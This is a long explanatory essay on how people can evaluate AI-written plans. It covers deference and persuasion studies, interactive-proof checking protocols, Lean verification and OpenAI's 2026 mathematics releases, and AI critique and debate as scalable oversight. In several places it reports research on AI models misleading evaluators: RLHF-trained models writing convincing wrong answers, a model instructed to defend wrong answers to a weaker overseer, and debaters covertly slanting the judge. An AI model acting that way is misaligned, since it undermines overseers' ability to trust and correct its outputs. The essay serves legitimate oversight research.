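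Deferring to a system that knows more can be sensible, and the participants would have scored slightly higher if they had deferred every time. But a review that always ends in acceptance provides no protection, because the evaluator adopts every mistake the system makes. The official also hasn't been told how often her system is right about ten-year droughts.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more hopeful, finding that people and an AI system did better together than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse if they talked to the system for more than one turn. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the system's answer on the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things the system doesn't.

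### How explanations and volume persuade

The official's system will also argue for its plan and answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people at changing minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. The researchers, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

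Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

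Most of this advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems could provide. They replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to the debaters' length and speed, it persuaded people no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

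Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

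It is not clear why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include something that appeals to a given reader. People may also treat many arguments as a sign of a strong case. If either of the last two explanations is right, 37 unchecked claims would give the official no better reason to accept the plan than 12 would.

These experiments don't show how often an evaluator would accept a bad plan. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade, and the participants were not responsible for a decision. Most of the experiments also concerned political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. In the last experiment, however, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Talking to an AI system raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation, while canvassers from a firm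 that had raised money for the same charity raised them by 7 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not help a council that votes the same week, but it might matter if the plan came back for a second vote the following year.

A long proposal is also a problem, even if it contains no rhetoric. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, the official would need eight hours to read the drought plan once, without checking anything. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had about six minutes for each proposal of under 300 words, and misreading was still one of the main reasons they disagreed.

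### The dispute over training and convincing errors

Training on human approval could teach AI systems to write more convincing mistakes. For some time, the main experimental evidence came from Wen and colleagues, who measured how often people accepted a system's wrong answers before and after such training. For questions about a text, the rate rose from 41% to 65% in one version and from 47% to 70% in another. For computer programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

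People had only three minutes to judge each answer about a text, and the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one in full would take most people about 15 minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and gave the models unusual opportunities to exploit flaws in the scoring. When they fixed these problems in one of the three experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. A reader who commented on their forum post about the critique said that Wen defends the setup as realistic, but was not convinced.

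In the forum version of their critique, Chandna and colleagues write that training on human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has already happened in practice. They object that the original experiments do not demonstrate it. The bugs affected how the models learned to write their answers, so the experiments may still provide evidence about how people in a hurry respond to a misleading argument. But the rise from 41% to 65% is not a reliable estimate of what ordinary training does.

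*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its answers received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This suggests that approval and misleading language can rise together, but these results do not measure how many more wrong answers people would accept as a result.

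### Which remedies have measured effects

One remedy is to show people the case for both answers. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave half the participants two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation began. These participants deferred less to the system. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave the system's answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5.0 for the other participants. They were also more accurate when the system was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

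Participants who saw the arguments scored 73%, against 69% for those who did not, but the planned tests found no reliable improvement in overall accuracy. Their probability estimates were slightly further from the truth on average, probably because the system was usually right and the other group trusted it more. For the official, judging good plans slightly less accurately may be acceptable if the arguments help her catch a disastrous one.

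Researchers also recommend deciding before seeing the advice, but these experiments do not show how much this helps. All the participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiments recorded a first guess before they saw the system's answer, and they still deferred to it. All the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study scored the proposals alone before discussing them, so the study had no comparison group that discussed them first. The best available comparison is the group of ten who never saw the AI's answers, and their average accuracy was no higher.

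An early judgement still gives the official a record of what her staff thought before the system influenced them. If her economist expected a 20% price rise to cut household use by 3%, but an hour later accepts the plan's figure of 8%, she can ask him what changed his mind. He may have found a good study in the plan's references, or he may have just trusted the plan's confident wording.

Paying people for good answers had little measurable effect. In the first experiment, telling participants about a possible £6 bonus changed neither their accuracy nor how much they deferred. In the second, the freelancers who earned $15 for each correct answer scored about 75%, roughly what they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer.

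Limiting the length of the advisor's argument more clearly reduces its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found that length limits cut the AI system's influence on opinions by 4.2 points, from about 14. They did not test whether this helps people tell good proposals from bad ones, and a short summary could leave out the page that contains the flaw. The official could ask for one page listing the claims her decision depends on, and use the other 399 pages to check them.

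She could combine several of these measures before Friday. Two staff members would write down their own estimates before opening the plan. Each would then read the one-page summary alongside the strongest case against the plan, which a colleague or a second AI system could write. They would score the plan separately and state their confidence before discussing it.

If they disagreed because one had misread a table, the discussion would probably resolve it. If they both approved of the groundwater chapter but had little confidence in their judgement, she would learn almost nothing from their agreement. She would do better to spend the remaining time finding a claim there that someone could test against the well records.

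## Breaking a claim into checks a person can carry out

The groundwater chapter may be too long and technical for anyone on the official's staff to judge as a whole. But someone who can't judge a whole argument can often check a single figure, step or record in it. Well-chosen checks can limit the chance of accepting a false claim, even if the system that made it knows far more than the checker. The number of checks needed depends on how many places a mistake would show up in, and ranges from five to more than a thousand in the examples below.

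### Questioning someone who knows more

Suppose a man claims he can tell the water of two springs apart by taste. The official can't taste any difference, but she can still test him. While his back is turned, she tosses a coin to choose a spring, fills a glass from it, and asks him which spring the water came from. If he can't tell, he has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, whatever he says, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. If he gets all ten right, she has strong evidence of a difference she can't taste, although she doesn't know how he does it.

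This test is a simple interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A prover with unlimited ability tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks partly random questions. The randomness is essential because, if the official alternated between the springs, a man who noticed the pattern could pass without tasting anything.

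Such a procedure can be judged by its soundness and completeness. Soundness is an upper bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Completeness is a lower bound on the chance that she accepts a true claim from an honest prover. In the tasting test, the soundness bound is 1 in 1,024, and completeness is 100% if a man who can tell the springs apart never makes a mistake. The official can rely on the soundness bound without trusting the man, which is why the idea appeals to people who evaluate AI systems.

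In principle, interactive proofs work even for some claims that have no known short written evidence, such as the claim that no delivery route is shorter than a given one. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that they exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, however long the computer takes. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power, and the verifier would want a computer to handle the algebra in the questions.

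### A protocol that allows for human mistakes

In the classical theory, the verifier is a computer program that carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who questions a language model and sometimes gets a check wrong. Their protocol has six steps:

1. The evaluator fixes the claim and any records it refers to. If the advisor later revises its answer, she has to start a new review.
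2. She decides on the highest chance of false acceptance she will tolerate, δ, and the largest number of rounds she has time for, T.
3. She chooses a check and asks the advisor for the details she needs, such as the two entries that show where a repair crew will be in May.
4. She carries out the check. If it fails, she rejects the claim.
5. If it passes, she increases a running score that started at 1. She multiplies the score by 1/q̄, where q̄ is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim would pass this check.
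6. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%. If she runs out of rounds before then, she rejects it.

The bound q̄ allows for her mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly. Then q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check she gets wrong. If q is 1/2 and c is 99%, then q̄ is 0.505, and each pass multiplies the score by about 1.98 rather than 2.

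Questions that only clarify what the advisor meant use up rounds without raising the score. The evaluator can also follow up on anything that looks suspicious, as long as she keeps making random checks with a probability she sets before each round. She gets credit only for the random checks, because she doesn't know how likely her follow-up questions are to expose a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this protocol. The first is about soundness. If the claim is false, then for every strategy the advisor might use,

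Pr(accept) ≤ δ.

A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄. A pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄ and a failure reduces it to zero, so a false claim's score doesn't rise on average. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so a false claim has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20.

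The other theorem is about completeness. Suppose the claim is true and the advisor is honest. Let a₁ be the lowest chance that the advisor gives an adequate answer in round 1, let c₁ be the lowest chance that the evaluator carries out that round's check correctly, and so on. If K rounds without a mistake are enough to reach the threshold, and K is no larger than T, then

Pr(accept) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

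Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected because a reviewer makes a mistake. A review can therefore have too many checks as well as too few.

The theorems don't give values for q, c and a. The evaluator has to justify these values for her own task, and they have to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation. For example, an advisor could supply accurate records in such a confusing layout that she misreads them. Her average success rate in past reviews would not rule this out. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

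The soundness bound also covers only one review of one claim. If the advisor submits a corrected version after every rejection, false versions get more chances to pass. If 14 false versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The protocol also applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, so the council can't use it to judge whether the plan divides the burden fairly.

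#### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model took the evaluator's place. It could accept the first model's answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest part of the argument. They compared the answers it accepted unchanged with all the others, using 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond test.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94% of the answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right, compared with 51% of the rest. The figures were 98% and 63% for a pair of OpenAI models, and 97% and 91% for a pair of Google models, though the Google difference is small enough to be due to chance.

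The results were worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones, so its acceptance did not indicate that an answer was right. The results were better when Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5. Gemini accepted 74% of the right first answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A person who questions an advisor about an unfamiliar subject might easily do the same.

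In another test, they gave Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that a smaller model was questioning it, and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, though the increase may be due to chance.

These simulations tested free conversation rather than the protocol. The questioning models didn't make random checks with known error rates or keep a score, so the results aren't evidence for or against the theorems.

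### How many checks are enough

Suppose the drought plan includes a reservoir repair schedule that has to meet 20 requirements. For example, no crew can be in two places at once, and the two reservoirs must never be out of service in the same month. The official's staff list the requirements themselves before they question the system, so that its answers can't change what they check. The schedule breaks exactly one requirement, but the staff don't know this.

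If a proposal conflicts with one of 20 requirements, an evaluator who checks one requirement at random has a 19 in 20 chance of missing the conflict. If they draw from all 20 each time, the chance of missing it in n draws is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after 59 draws. Checking all 20 once is much better because it takes about a third of the work and is certain to expose the conflict if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Even without repeating a requirement, an evaluator drawing at random would need 19 draws for a 95% chance of finding it.

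Longer lists of requirements are harder to check reliably. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements and a person who does each check correctly 90% of the time. She would need 332 passes to reach the 5% target if every check were random, and 1,663 if only a fifth of them were. Over that many passes, she would almost certainly make a mistake and reject a good schedule.

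#### A test that needs only five rounds

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 needs far fewer checks. It applies to matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, one pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the matching entries, and adds the results. This takes a lot of arithmetic when the matrices are large.

Suppose a system claims that AB = C for matrices A, B and C. The checker picks a random column vector t of zeros and ones, computes Bt and then A(Bt), and compares the result with Ct. If C is correct, the two always match. This check avoids multiplying A by B, which would be most of the work.

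For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the system reports 51 instead of 50, the four possible choices of t give these results:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
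| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

The same thing happens with matrices of any size. If an entry of C is wrong, changing the digit of t that corresponds to its column from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so the sides can match for at most one of the two values. Each round therefore has at least a 1 in 2 chance of exposing the error, and five rounds have at most a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of missing it. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, ordinary multiplication takes about two billion additions and multiplications, while five rounds take about 30 million.

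Human mistakes widen the gap between the two examples. Suppose a person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and that any slip makes a true claim fail:

| | Random draws from 20 requirements | Freivalds' test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one correct check exposes a single fault | 1 in 20 | At least 1 in 2 |
| Correct checks needed to bring the chance of a miss below 5% | 59 | 5 |
| Chance that a true claim survives all of them | 55% | 95% |

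If the staff check each of the 20 requirements once, a true claim has an 82% chance of passing. They could raise that chance by asking a colleague to repeat any check that fails, but this would also give a false claim another chance to pass, so they would have to recalculate the error bound.

A few checks are enough only if any error would show up in many of the possible checks. One wrong entry in a matrix product makes at least half of all possible checks fail, whereas one conflict in the schedule makes only one in 20 fail. Before deciding how many checks to make, the official should ask how many of the possible checks would reveal a serious mistake.

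People can sometimes arrange information so that an error in one place shows up elsewhere. In double-entry bookkeeping, accountants record every payment in two accounts, so one wrong entry throws the totals out of balance. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten in a longer form that gives a checker at least an even chance of catching a false claim by reading only a few symbols chosen at random. But these longer proofs are meant for computers, and nobody knows how to rewrite an argument about farmers' behaviour this way.

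Splitting a claim into small checks doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. They assume that she multiplies the grids correctly about 94% of the time, which leaves a 6% chance of accepting a wrong answer. With the same total effort, five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce this to about 3%, but her chance of accepting a right answer also falls, from 94% to 91%. The comparison depends on figures that nobody has measured. If they halve the assumed mental load of multiplying the grids, direct multiplication also reduces false acceptance to about 3%, and she accepts a right answer 97% of the time.

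### Giving each step to a different judge

In the protocol, one person sees the whole conversation. Another approach, factored evaluation, is to cut an argument into steps and give each one to a different judge, who sees little or nothing of the rest. A rule then combines their verdicts, for example by accepting the argument only if every judge accepts their step. If this worked, the official could replace one expert's week of reading with an hour from each of forty people.

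William Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2020 with judges who each saw a single step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Small errors can add up. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each checked by one judge who is right 95% of the time. If every judge has to approve, a valid argument has only a 36% chance of acceptance. Allowing one objection raises this to 74%, but it also raises the chance of accepting an argument with one bad step from 2% to 40%. If three judges checked each step and the majority decided, a valid argument would have an 86% chance of passing every step, provided that the judges made their mistakes independently. They probably wouldn't if the step was confusingly written.

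Some faults are also invisible to anyone who sees only one step. The groundwater chapter might use "capacity" to mean a reservoir's total volume in step 3 and its usable volume in step 12. Each step could look fine by itself, and only someone who read both would notice that the meaning had changed.

### Letting a computer check every step

Mathematicians can avoid most of these problems by having a computer check the proof. Proof assistants, such as Lean, are programs that check arguments written in a formal language. Someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in that language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Because the kernel checks every step, it will find even a mistake that appears in only one place.

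A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is, but she does have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. She should also have Lean list the axioms the proof relies on, because an author can add new ones or mark a missing step with "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning.

Even a complete proof may prove the wrong statement. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone uses natural numbers to calculate the water in a reservoir, taking last month's volume, adding the inflow and subtracting what people used. For any plan, even one that empties the reservoir in a year, Lean will accept a proof that the volume never falls below zero. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether people would have enough water, which is what the official wanted to know.

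This difference between what somebody proved and what they meant is often called the specification gap. Lean can't close it, because the intended meaning is not part of the code. People can reduce the risk by having someone other than the advisor write the formal statement before the advisor starts on the proof. They can also test the statement on cases where they know the answer, such as a plan that obviously drains the reservoir.

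#### When the code and the paper differ

There can be a related gap between a formal proof and the ordinary written proof that accompanies it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations that describe moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find a solution, and putting it into formal language and verifying it took another 17 hours.

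OpenAI published a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't correspond. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identifies a mismatch in an estimate called Lemma 8.6, and finds that the code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions than the paper does.

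Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The code may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work can't assume that Lean has checked the version she read in the paper.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

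On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful chatbot service.

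For OpenAI's earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote Lean versions of all ten arguments. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

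OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error had broken. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

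Spot checks would probably miss a mistake in a single line of a long proof. Lean would catch a sign error that broke the argument, as long as the code contained the same argument as the paper.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the total. This figure counts only the problems that somebody found within a day, so it isn't a good estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are more than half.

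Coverage also varied between subjects. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

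Other mathematicians commented on the writing, which matters most when reading a proof is the only way to check it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at and thought their citations of other people's work were better. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

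Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help readers estimate how many of the published proofs are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 attempts produced wrong proofs and OpenAI's review caught 95% of them. About 50 wrong proofs would still be published. These figures are invented. To make a real estimate, readers would need to know how often the model was wrong and how well OpenAI's review worked.

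A Lean version doesn't settle other questions, such as whether a result is new or whether it matters. Later in October, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, along with a Lean proof. The experts who agreed to examine the result include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, they stressed in an open letter that their involvement does not certify the result.

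The official could ask the system for a Lean proof that the repair schedule meets its 20 requirements. Her staff would then not need to check each requirement by hand. They would still have to confirm that the formal version matches their list and uses the right records, and ask an engineer whether the list leaves out anything important.

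## Using other AI systems as critics and debaters

The official can't use Lean to check whether the valley's farmers will keep to their new crops, or whether the groundwater chapter leaves something out. She could ask other AI systems about these questions, since they read much faster than her staff and may know more. But she can't verify their opinions any better than she can verify the plan. Researchers have therefore looked for ways an evaluator can learn from AI systems she doesn't fully trust.

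### What the evaluator sees and decides

An AI critic reads a proposal and lists its possible flaws. For each one, the official checks the relevant passage to decide whether the flaw is real. She then has to decide whether the real flaws are serious enough to reject the proposal, and how much it means that the critic found nothing else.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a way to measure whether critics help. Researchers take a real answer and add a subtle mistake to a copy. They randomly show each reviewer the original or the altered copy, with or without a critic's help, and count how often reviewers find the mistake. When his team tried this with summaries, people who saw AI-written critiques found more flaws, though he called the effect subtle. An audience member objected that a critic might learn to recognise traces of the tampering rather than the mistake.

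In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer while the evaluator questions it. She decides when to stop and whether to accept the answer, without hearing from anyone who has a reason to contradict the system. Zhang and colleagues point out that most people who ask an AI system for advice are in this position. In experiments, researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so an evaluator who always agreed would score 50%.

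Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a third arrangement:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither has a reason to help the other.

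The judge sees two opposing cases and makes one decision. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. If the systems had learned from many debates that false answers lose, people could later ask them for an answer without holding a debate. The official would instead be using debate to review a single plan, with systems that may never have been trained this way.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

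### Why one step can settle a long argument

Suppose an AI system claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100, a 31-digit number. The judge can test whether a single number is prime, but could never count all the primes in that range. The system must therefore give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to the total.

If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and a second system says which. The first system then splits that half in two, and they continue in the same way. After 100 splits, only one number is left, and the first system has made a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge tests the number and rules against the first system. If the original total was right, the first system can give true counts throughout, so the second system has no false count to attack.

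The judge has done 100 additions and one test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle the same large class of problems that Shamir's interactive proofs cover. They treat this as an analogy for human judges, who make mistakes. Their scheme could also require the honest system to carry out an impossibly long calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest system's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

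Irving and colleagues also give an everyday example in which two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after hearing about the passport would wrongly choose Alaska. The debate should therefore end when one side has nothing more to add, even if the judge felt sure earlier.

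#### A budget dispute that ends at one clause

The same procedure can work on the drought plan's budget. The advisor puts the cost at £412 million over ten years. Suppose the authority can borrow up to £420 million, and a second AI system claims the plan will cost £436 million.

| Round | The advisor's breakdown | The opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £230 million in years 1 to 5, and £182 million in years 6 to 10 | Accepts the first figure, but puts the second at £206 million |
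| 2 | In years 6 to 10, £64 million for repairs, £70 million for pumping and £48 million for the rest | Puts pumping at £94 million |
| 3 | Pumping takes 500 million kilowatt-hours at 14p each | Accepts the quantity, but puts the price at 18.8p |
| 4 | The electricity contract fixes the price at 14p for all ten years | Clause 7 raises it to 18.8p after year 5 |

The official checks that each breakdown adds up, then reads clause 7. If the figure there is 18.8p, the advisor has left out £24 million and the plan breaks the borrowing limit. She doesn't need to understand how anyone forecast the other costs.

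If the figure in clause 7 is 14p, she knows this objection fails. But she has good reason to accept the £412 million figure only if the opponent would have found any better objection that existed. Both systems also accepted the figure of 500 million kilowatt-hours, so if it is wrong, the debate would never expose the error.

### The first experiments with judges

To test debate, researchers need questions with known answers that the judge can't answer alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had matched to the text. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and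 colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy with no help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
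| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges seem to have done well with GPT-4 as a consultant because it was unpersuasive when it argued for wrong answers. In those cases, judges chose the wrong answer 13% of the time, compared with 40% when the consultant was human. A more skilful AI consultant might mislead judges as often as the humans did.

Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after human debate, the honest debater had not used important evidence well, a problem better debaters might avoid. In 25% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

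Khan and colleagues tested how judges' accuracy changes as the AI systems become more persuasive. They had AI models write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model found most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters' arguments were selected this way, and less accurate when consultants' were. This is good evidence for debate on questions that quotations from a short story can settle, but the groundwater chapter may depend on reasoning that no quotation would settle.

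In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they tried, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI models as judges. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but giving the judge the text worked better still. When everyone had the same information, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. So if the official has time to read the contract, she should read it rather than hold a debate about it.

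Consultancy is easy to outperform when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half of the time, so Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system choose which answer to defend, as a real advisor would. Under consultancy, judges were equally likely to believe the system whether its choice was right or wrong. Debate led them to reject many more of its wrong choices and accept slightly fewer of its right ones. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile when evaluating a plan that could leave a region without water.

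### Judges with opinions and debaters with tricks

Unlike the people who judged the story questions, the official's staff already have opinions about the valley. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 on factual claims about the disease. Both groups judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

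Later work gives less reason to think that the truth has an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people who started out unsure of false claims as easily as true ones. False claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but such people were rare, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. However, nobody argued the other side in these conversations.

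Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks sway people who read both sides of a debate. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to add length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim for the reader to fix on. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which tricks worked.

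Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect than they measured. But they wrote the tricks from a list of instructions, and a system trained over thousands of debates against human judges might find more effective ones.

A debater can manipulate the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater can usually win in several ways and may choose the one that serves another aim. They prove that, in one type of debate, a debater can slant each statement too slightly to affect the outcome, and that the information it passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, the advisor might win the budget debate fairly while drawing every example from farmers who waste water. The official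 would reach the right conclusion about the budget, then judge what is fair to the valley with those examples in mind. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for a consistent slant across many rounds, which means more work for the judge.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the stronger player has rating H and the weaker has rating G, the weaker player's expected chance of winning is

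1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

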